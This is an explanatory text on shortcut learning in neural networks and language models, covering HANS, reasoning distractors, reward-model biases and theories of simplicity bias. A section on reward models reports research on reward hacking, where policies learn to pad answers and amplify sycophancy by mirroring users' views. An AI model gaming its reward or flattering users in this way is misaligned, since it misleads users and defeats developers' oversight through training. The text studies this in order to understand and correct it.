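Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 100%, but some of this improvement may have come from new shortcuts. In a follow-up experiment, all the added pairs with passive sentences were examples of non-entailment. BERT then scored 0% on passive pairs with entailment, probably because it had learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment.

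Researchers still often test remedies on BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 9.5% on sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. A method that finds shortcuts in the training data and counteracts them raised the score to 54.3%, though results varied widely across three training runs (±18.9 points).

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models on HANS without fine-tuning them. Some prompts included three solved MultiNLI examples, and others asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy on the pairs that break each rule.

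| Model and year of test | Prompt | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | none (fine-tuned) | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, 2024 | no examples | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, 2024 | three examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, 2024 | step by step | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini-Pro, 2024 | no examples | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | no examples | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
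| GPT-4, 2024 | three examples | 99.3% | 71.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | step by step | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |

GPT-4 had no trouble with plain word overlap but still made mistakes on the narrower rules. LLaMA-2 70B did much worse with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and answered "entailment" for almost every HANS pair. With the same kind of prompt, it scored 57.8% on a balanced sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, where a constant answer would score 33%, so a fixed preference for "entailment" does not fully explain the result. ChatGLM3-6B scored 0% on all three groups of rule-breaking pairs after seeing examples, but it also scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs, so it may have given the same answer nearly every time.

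Yuan and colleagues also tested the negation shortcut by adding an irrelevant true statement to each hypothesis, such as "and green is not red". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. With solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 83.0% to 67.3%. Negation probably explains only part of the drop, since repeating phrases such as "red is red" five times also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%.

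### Sentences without nouns

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on sentence pairs with every noun deleted (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026). People find many of these pairs difficult or impossible to label. They wanted to find out whether models that still label the pairs correctly are using leftover clues or recalling the original pairs from their training data.

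They measured the share of a model's advantage over guessing that remains after the deletion. With three labels, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% retains (60 − 33.3) / (80 − 33.3), or 57%. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues. They also had two other language models write new hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences from after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight models could have seen. Some of the new pairs imitate MultiNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known clues.

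| Model | MultiNLI accuracy, intact | Retained: MultiNLI | Retained: ANLI | Retained: new, MultiNLI style | Retained: new, few clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
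| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Every model retained more on the new pairs in MultiNLI's style than on those with few clues, and memorisation can't explain that. When the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models that took this test retained more on the pairs with few clues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had the smallest gap between MultiNLI and ANLI, but it answered only 400 questions per task.

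Exposure to the source text did not seem to help either. OLMo 2's training data contain the premises of about 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MultiNLI. Its successors, the OLMo 3 models, still retained far more on MultiNLI.

The experiment shows that models can use the clues when the nouns are missing, but not that they need them when the sentences are complete. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact new pairs with few clues.

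### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model can also associate the structure of a sentence with its topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes this structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If every geography question in the training data followed one such pattern, a model could learn to name a country whenever the pattern appeared.

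Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, with neutral wording along the lines of "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters completed 93%, 92% and 94% of the statements correctly when the patterns matched those from training. Accuracy fell to 42%, 51% and 40% when the researchers used a pattern from another subject area.

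Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the sentence pattern stayed the same, and the largest model still scored 93%. The paper also gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". But in the experiment, random words in the right pattern produced the expected answer only 13–24% of the time, so the model was not responding to the pattern alone.

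Because the neutral wording keeps out other clues, little besides the pattern indicates which fact about Paris is needed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn such a correlation when it is present, but weaker evidence that they would prefer it to a more meaningful clue.

To look for the same problem in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. They treated a prompt template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. When they reworded the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on familiar templates and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, GPT-4o 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick 33% on both.

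Sorting the templates this way would produce a gap even without a learned association, because a template that failed once is likely to fail again after a small change. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have been trained on the data. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

### Misleading cues in reasoning problems

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. A short distance is normally a good reason to walk, so a model could easily rely on it as a shortcut here.

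In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model fully accounted for the need to bring the car, distance would not affect its answer about the car wash. In all seven, the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The need for the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the right answer, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

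A model can therefore answer correctly because of a general tendency to choose the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ in one small fact, such as whether an object is a couch or a lamp. A hidden constraint rules out the obvious choice in only one scenario of each pair. The table shows how often models chose the option that the constraint would require.

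| Model, 2026 | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models when the researchers counted only scenarios with the constraint, but fourth when they also counted the paired versions without it. A prompt tested as a remedy raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of questions, but did not make the model any better at telling the paired scenarios apart.

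Researchers test language models on math problems by changing details that should not affect how a problem is solved. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

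Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to math problems that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the small ones and answered 185. On the full set, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and the accuracy of stronger models such as o1-preview also fell substantially. They concluded that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

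The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight, the change was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. The retest did not include the irrelevant clauses.

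Errors caused by irrelevant clauses may not mean that a model lacks a method. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, recreated this test for Llama-3.3-70B, with harmless clauses of the same length as a control. They found that, in successive groups of layers, the model discards the details of the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. The misleading clauses disrupted the planning. Adjusting a small set of attention heads, which move information between words, corrected about half of the failures. The model seems to have a general procedure in which one step is easily disrupted.

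Reasoning at length reduces these errors but has not eliminated them. When *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to problems in Bangla, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompting fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Specialised reasoning models lost 14–20 points and used about five times as many tokens. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were also vulnerable. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), errors rose with the number of distractors, and rose faster in problems that needed more steps. Training on problems with difficult distractors improved accuracy even on out-of-distribution problems.

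### How reward models come to favour length and agreement

Developers often refine a language model with reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each answer. The score comes from a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one. The standard training loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and σ converts the difference into a probability.

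Suppose people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs because thorough answers tend to be longer. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring that answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other. Headings, bullet points or agreement with the user could raise an answer's score in the same way if they were more common in the chosen answers.

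Controlled rewrites can separate length from content. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewrote the chosen answers in 300 preference pairs at different lengths while preserving their content. A reward model that consistently prefers the longer version has a length bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested another shortcut by adding a spurious prefix to the data. A standard reward model trained with the prefix scored 11.4 points lower on familiar test data and 5.8 points lower on out-of-distribution data than one trained without it.

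Longer answers sometimes deserve a higher reward because they can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward rises with length when the added words are informative, and that simply penalising length during reinforcement learning can make a model worse. An alternative to a length penalty is to train the reward model with an information bottleneck.

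Problems grow when developers optimise a language model (the policy) against the reward model. The policy can learn to write longer answers that contain no more information. These answers no longer resemble the ones people compared to train the reward model, so optimisation itself causes a distribution shift. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models also learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and that the policy then amplifies this tendency, which results in sycophancy.

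*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a finding by Beigi and colleagues that a policy optimised to exploit either length bias or sycophancy bias alone also increases the other. Correcting one bias may therefore redirect the policy towards another.

Answer length and sycophancy are hard to measure separately. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited 1,200 responses from Gemini models and found that longer responses received higher sycophancy scores. The rank correlation was 0.18 overall and reached 0.55 in one category. The judges may have rated responses as more sycophantic because they were longer, or flattery may take more words. In the category where users sought validation, the correlation was slightly negative because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive, so a bias towards length can't be the whole explanation.

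### Whether scale removes textual shortcuts

One objection is that many of these results come from small or outdated models, and that larger models with broader training would not depend on such crude rules. This is largely true for plain word overlap, as GPT-4's perfect score on the rule-breaking pairs indicates. Part of the improvement comes from better use of rare examples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) counted 727 MultiNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, using its own criteria. Removing them from the training data made pretrained models significantly worse on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs did not. Pretraining had helped the models generalise from these few pairs, but they still needed the pairs in the training data.

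Model size alone has had mixed effects on shortcut use. Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models use shortcuts more. Their LLaMA-2 results support this when the prompt includes examples, but without examples the 70B model did slightly better than the 7B model on all three groups of rule-breaking pairs. The two OLMo 3 models retained almost the same share of their MultiNLI performance without nouns, although one is more than four times the size of the other. In the sentence-pattern experiment, the largest OLMo-2 model lost as much accuracy as the smallest. Newer models still struggle with questions like the car-wash one. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on a broader set of questions in which something has to be at the destination.

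High scores on old tests are weak evidence that models have stopped using shortcuts. HANS has been public since 2019, and BERT's perfect score after extra training shows that a model can learn the test's sentence types without learning the general principle. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) reports that models deliberately contaminated with benchmark data became significantly less accurate when the neurons associated with shortcuts were suppressed. Scores near the maximum also hide differences. On Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new pairs, every model scored above 93% in both styles when the text was intact, and the effect of the clues appeared only when words were deleted.

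Tests can also exaggerate the problem. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI sentence pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing, but correcting for its preference for that answer raised the figure to 49%.

A model may also answer from incomplete input for legitimate reasons. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute mainly to knowledge of biology. Similarly, *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models taking multiple-choice tests scored much higher on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions it flagged as containing shortcuts than on the rest.

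## Why networks learn the easier feature first

Image networks learned to use JPEG settings even though the objects in the photographs were far more informative, and BERT relied on word overlap despite the exceptions in MultiNLI. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on how easily the network can learn it, as well as on how well it predicts the label. Researchers have explained why in two ways. One compares how many bits it takes to describe the training labels using different rules. The other examines how a network learns each feature during gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of its weights.

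### The cost of a rule and of its mistakes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a description has two parts:

total cost = L(p) + N × b

L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule p, N is the number of training examples, and b is the average number of bits needed to state a label once the rule is known. The rule assigns a probability to each possible label, and the number of bits needed to state a label is −log₂ of its probability. I(X;Z), by contrast, measures bits of information about the input.

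Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to state and is right 90% of the time. If it gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.9, encoding a label takes 0.15 bits when the rule is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, or 0.469 bits on average. A shape rule takes 2,000 bits to state but is always right, so its labels take no further bits. For N examples, the two totals are equal when 100 + 0.469N = 2,000, or N ≈ 4,050, and the shape rule has the smaller total after that. If the colour rule were right 99% of the time and gave its predictions a probability of 0.99, a label would take 0.081 bits on average, and the totals would be equal at about 23,500 examples.

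| Training examples | Colour rule, 90% right | Colour rule, 99% right | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 181 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 908 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 30,000 | 14,170 bits | 2,524 bits | 2,000 bits |

If colour matched the label in every training example, the shape rule would never give the shorter description, however much data of the same kind one collected. With fewer than about 190 examples, even the 90% colour rule, which takes 100 bits to state, doesn't shorten the description compared with listing the labels at one bit each.

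More data can also push a learner away from the core feature. Suppose 5% of the recorded labels are wrong, so the shape rule matches 95% of them, and the colour rule matches 85%. A watermark in each image shows which of two sources it came from, and colour has the opposite meaning in each source. A rule that uses both watermark and colour matches every recorded label, including the wrong ones, but takes 10,000 bits to state. The total number of bits needed to state a rule and correct its errors is then smallest for the colour rule up to about 5,900 examples, for the shape rule from there to about 27,900, and for the watermark rule beyond that. The watermark rule would fail on a new source with unfamiliar watermarks.

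Marty and colleagues describe these two thresholds as the limits of a range in which learning is robust. The range would be empty if the watermark rule took only 3,000 bits to state. As the amount of data grew, the watermark rule would then give a shorter total description than the shape rule before the shape rule gave a shorter one than the colour rule, so no amount of data would favour shape.

### Measuring the cost of a rule

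A neural network has no written rule whose bits one could count, so Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) with prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same images and the same untrained network, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first label, using the network's prediction to shorten the message. Both then train their networks on that label, and the sender uses the improved prediction to transmit the next one. Early labels take about a bit each, because the network's predictions are near chance, and later ones take less. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without further messages.

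Some of the transmitted bits would have been necessary even with the final network. The rest are the bits needed to convey the rule. Suppose labels take 0.8 bits each on average over the first 1,000 examples, 0.3 over the next 1,000 and 0.1 from then on. The excess over 0.1 is 700 + 200 = 900 bits, which is the amount attributed to the rule. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the researchers retrain only at exponentially growing dataset sizes.

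A rule is simple, in this sense, if a particular network can learn it from few examples. Its simplicity therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as the rule itself.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

To test the theory, the team built a variant of Coloured MNIST from a larger collection of handwritten digits. The task is the same, but red and green have opposite meanings in the two environments.

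In one setup, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always did. In the other, each environment supplied half of the images, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels and filled the rightmost column of pixels with a random pattern from a set of 50 specific to each environment. A network that memorised the 100 patterns could identify an image's environment, determine which label its colour indicated and recover even the flipped labels.

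The researchers trained small networks on datasets of many sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time between test images to measure how much accuracy fell. Without watermarks, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. With watermarks, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and the networks switched to the watermarks at larger sizes. The switches happened at roughly the dataset sizes the theory predicted, but they were gradual, whereas in the theory the learner replaces one feature with another all at once.

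The researchers then varied the difficulty of the task. Making colour less reliable made the switch to shape happen earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, since every prediction could be off by the same factor.

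This is good evidence that the theory works for this task, but the predictions are not independent of the networks they describe, because the team estimated each rule's description length by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. The result therefore shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which feature a network will use when the features are available together, but not that networks minimise description length more generally.

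The test was also narrow. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and processed 32-by-32-pixel images, because the estimates required training many networks. The candidate rules used separate features, whereas real models often combine several partly reliable ones. The theory suggests that limiting the training data could keep a model from learning a complex environmental cue, but applying this idea would require knowing the competing features in advance.

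Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned much of the structure they need. That would fit the earlier finding that pretrained language models could learn from just 727 exceptions to the word-overlap rule.

### What happens during training

The other explanation starts from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Their synthetic examples had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict every label. Along one coordinate, a single cut separated the classes. Along each of the others, the classes alternated in five or more bands, so separating them took at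 least four cuts.

In the synthetic tests, networks used only the simplest coordinate. Shuffling its values between examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other coordinates at once had no effect. Changing the optimiser, activation function or initial weights did not prevent this. Four standard image networks also relied entirely on the digit when each image consisted of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

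Shah and colleagues built these features in by hand. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined simplicity bias more generally and showed that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

One possible mechanism is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the probability is 50%, and falls to 0.01 once colour alone raises the probability to 99%. The example then contributes a fiftieth as much to learning shape. Examples in which colour is misleading still have large gradients, but a big enough network can fit them by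 memorising them.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that a stronger feature can suppress a weaker one in this way in a simplified model with two classes and two coupled features. They also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can get every move right by following the arrows, and training then doesn't push it to learn chess.

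Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. On Coloured MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to that of a network trained on greyscale images. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by 3 points. The researchers tuned the Coloured MNIST penalty using the test environment, and the CelebA version had four settings to tune, so these results are better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the method would work on an unknown shift.

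The Coloured MNIST network had still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in colour, so its predictions usually followed shape when both were present.

### Predictive and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that the "strength" of a feature in this theory mixes two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. It depends on factors such as the size of the feature's signal and the number of nonlinear steps needed to recover it.

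One study used synthetic data to vary a feature's reliability and the size of its signal separately. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable but had a larger signal. The study compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, since some reliance can be justified when features are correlated. When the shortcut's signal was large enough, networks relied more on it than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones.

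In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square each partly predicted the label. A ResNet-18 favoured the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) describe how networks learn the easier feature first, using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. The approximation splits what the network learns into separate patterns, each with a number λ that sets its learning speed. With squared-error loss, the error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If a shortcut's λ is ten times that of the core feature, 63% of the core feature's initial error remains when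 the shortcut's error has fallen to 1% of its initial value.

Shortcuts remain influential after training ends, which faster learning alone would not explain. Lim and colleagues find that the spread of the data is one reason. They model the training set as clusters and derive the final weight a linear network gives to each cluster's direction. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the weight is π / (s + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average variance within clusters. With s = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both would get a weight of 1.

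This is compatible with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because Hermann and colleagues measured bias relative to the best classifier for the training data, and the unequal weights in Lim and colleagues' formula belong to the best linear fit. The formula explains how a network can rely on a shortcut without misfitting its training distribution. The team also showed that a shortcut can still dominate when training limits the network's confidence, as spectral decoupling does. In tests with a ResNet-18 on realistic images, the shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but more available.

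### Where the explanations disagree

Prequential coding already partly accounts for availability. Enlarging the circle leaves the rule about its colour unchanged, but if networks then learn the rule from fewer examples, its estimated code length falls. The two explanations should usually agree on this point.

The description-length account and the formula of Lim and colleagues differ on the effect of more data. If a core feature is always right and a shortcut sometimes fails, the description-length account implies that a large enough dataset will favour the core feature. In the formula, only the proportions of the clusters matter, so ten times as much data with the same proportions changes nothing. However, a linear network may have no better rule available.

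An experiment by Shah and colleagues looks like a counterexample to the description-length account. They made the simplest coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels correctly. Each of the other coordinates, now with seven bands, still predicted every label. The networks ignored the bands anyway and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, even though they could learn the bands from the same number of examples when the simple coordinate was removed.

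This result is still consistent with the description-length account. The labels of the uninformative examples take one bit each to encode and the others almost nothing, for an average of 0.1 bits per label. With 40,000 examples, the number Shah and colleagues used for the noiseless version, the total is 4,000 bits. Learning the bands might well take more bits than that, even if 40,000 examples are enough to learn them. With a million examples, the total would be 100,000 bits, far more than learning the bands could plausibly take. If networks still ignored the bands with that many examples, that would be strong evidence against the account.

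The effect of changing the training method is harder to explain with the description-length account. In the training data of Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so with enough data the shortest description must use colour, alone or together with shape. But a network trained with spectral decoupling mostly followed shape when the two conflicted, and its training accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training. Gradient starvation predicts this kind of change. The description-length account treats a different training method as a different learner, so L(p) would have to be estimated again, but no new estimate would make shape the better choice in a very large dataset.

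### Whether compression favours stable features

Dittrich and Kinne (2025) are more optimistic in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*. They claim that when conditions keep changing, efficient compression favours features whose relation to the label stays the same, because shortcuts incur a growing "exception tax".

In their simplest example, one feature always equals the label, while another equals it in one context and is its opposite in the other. The learner can't observe the context. If the reversed context supplies 10% of the examples, encoding the labels with a rule based on the reversing feature takes at least 0.469 bits per label, however many examples there are. A rule based on the stable feature also requires some bits because the learner has to discover it, but under standard assumptions their total grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

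A learner might avoid the shortcut's mistakes by storing a correction for each environment. If the shortcut takes 100 bits to state, each correction 50 and the stable rule 2,000, the stable rule takes fewer bits than the shortcut plus its corrections once there are more than (2,000 − 100) / 50 = 38 environments. Dittrich and Kinne note that the crossover comes later if the corrections follow a pattern that lets the learner compress them.

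The argument holds only if the learner encounters the changes during training. In the bracket factory, the yellow lamp adds no penalty for the model until maintenance staff replace it, after training has ended. Compressing the original photographs gives the model no information about that later change.

Some variation in how well colour predicts the label is not enough to make a network favour shape either. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment of Coloured MNIST and 90% in the other, so encoding the labels still takes fewer bits with colour than with shape. Suppose a third environment of equal size were added in which colour is right only 10% of the time. Colour would then be right 60% of the time overall and would require 0.971 bits per label, so shape would be the better single feature at 0.811. But if the environment could also be identified from each image, a rule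 that adjusted the meaning of colour to each environment would require only 0.553 bits per label. With enough data from those three environments, colour would again have the advantage.

Marty and colleagues' watermark experiment shows the same problem in trained networks. Colour reversed its meaning in half of the images, which is as much variation as two environments can provide, but with large datasets the networks still learned a rule that depended on recognising the environment. Dittrich and Kinne would expect such rules to become too complex as the number of environments grows, but an experiment with two environments can't test that.

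Some spurious features would survive even in very varied data. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that a camera artefact can predict the label in every environment the learner encounters, in which case compression does not favour removing it. They also expect models trained passively on fixed datasets to be more prone to shortcuts. Data augmentation can supply some of the missing variation, but only in the properties it alters. Blurring, for example, made image networks less sensitive to file processing but not to cameras.

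Their paper reports no new experiments. They propose testing whether the extra cost of shortcuts grows in proportion to the number of environments, and whether models that compress more efficiently are also more robust. For the second test, they suggest that a correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 trained models would undermine the claim.

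## How memorising the exceptions makes a model depend on the shortcut

A network that learns the easier feature first could still learn the correct one later. In the bracket factory, the lamp rule mislabels 500 of the 10,000 photographs, and a network that learned to detect cracks would label them all correctly. But a large network can also reach the same 100% training accuracy by keeping the lamp rule and memorising the 500 exceptions one by one, using details such as the grease smudge.

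### From shortcut to zero loss

Suppose the network has learned the lamp rule and gives each of its predictions a probability of 95%. A photograph that obeys the rule has a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.05, and an exception has a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The 500 exceptions therefore make up about three quarters of the total loss.

The exceptions also keep the network from becoming more confident in the lamp. Each photograph's gradient is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label, so the 9,500 ordinary photographs push towards the lamp with a total strength of 9,500 × 0.05 = 475, which the 500 exceptions cancel with 500 × 0.95 = 475.

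Any feature that fits the exceptions now lowers the loss. Cracks would help with all of them, while a smudge or a patch of pixel noise helps with only one, but a network with enough weights can use thousands of such details. If these smudges and patches raise the probability of the correct label to 99% for every exception, the push against the lamp drops from 475 to 5. The ordinary photographs still push the other way, so the network relies on the lamp even more. Eventually every training label has a probability close to 100%, so the gradient is almost zero and further training will not make the network use cracks.

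### Why larger models did worse

In a 2020 paper on model size, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether the capacity to memorise makes a model depend more on shortcuts. They reweighted the loss so that every group counted equally, regardless of its size. For CelebA, they trained image networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random features from the output and trained a logistic regression on those features.

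| Dataset | Best small model: worst-group training error | Best small model: worst-group test error | Models with zero training error: worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Larger models had lower average test error, so selecting by average accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong model. The small models could not fit every example, so when the groups were weighted equally, they did best by relying on features that worked in every group.

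This result depends on the reweighting. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, because a model too small to memorise the minority can get those examples wrong with little increase in its average loss. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut without memorising the exceptions, but memorising them can cancel the benefit that reweighting brings in smaller models.

The pattern also appeared with 3,000 synthetic points, of which 2,700 belonged to the majority. Each point had 100 core measurements, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious measurements, equal to the spurious attribute plus noise with a variance of 1. The best rule based on the core measurements adds them up. The sum has a mean of +100 or −100 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 100) = 100, so it has the wrong sign 15.9% of the time, and a model that used this rule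 would have to memorise about 476 points. The spurious measurements almost always reveal the spurious attribute, so a model that used them would have to memorise only the 300 minority points.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed that, among models that fit the training data perfectly, training favours those that memorise fewer examples. The results fit this explanation. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Larger models did better on the worst group when the researchers made the spurious measurements uninformative or the groups equal in size. A model that used only the spurious measurements would get nearly every minority point wrong, so the 55% error suggests that the large models still made some use of the core measurements.

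A linear model can illustrate why training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. If each example includes its own high-dimensional vector of random noise, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The model can therefore memorise an example by adding weight along its noise vector, which barely changes the predictions for other examples. Each memorised example makes the weight vector longer, and logistic regression trained towards zero loss approaches the shortest weight vector that fits every example with a fixed margin.

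If the 3,000 points have perpendicular noise vectors of length 1, the smallest possible squared length is about 1,100 using only the spurious measurements and 1,390 using only the core ones. These values are proportionally closer than the counts of 300 and 476 because memorising a minority point also requires enough weight to outweigh the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that in such a setting a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without the noise features can stay below a quarter. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, whereas Waterbirds has about 19. The evidence for more realistic proportions comes from the experiments.

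### Discarding data and reweighting it

Reweighting fails in large models because it does not change how many examples they have to memorise. A loss that is nearly zero stays nearly zero when multiplied by nine.

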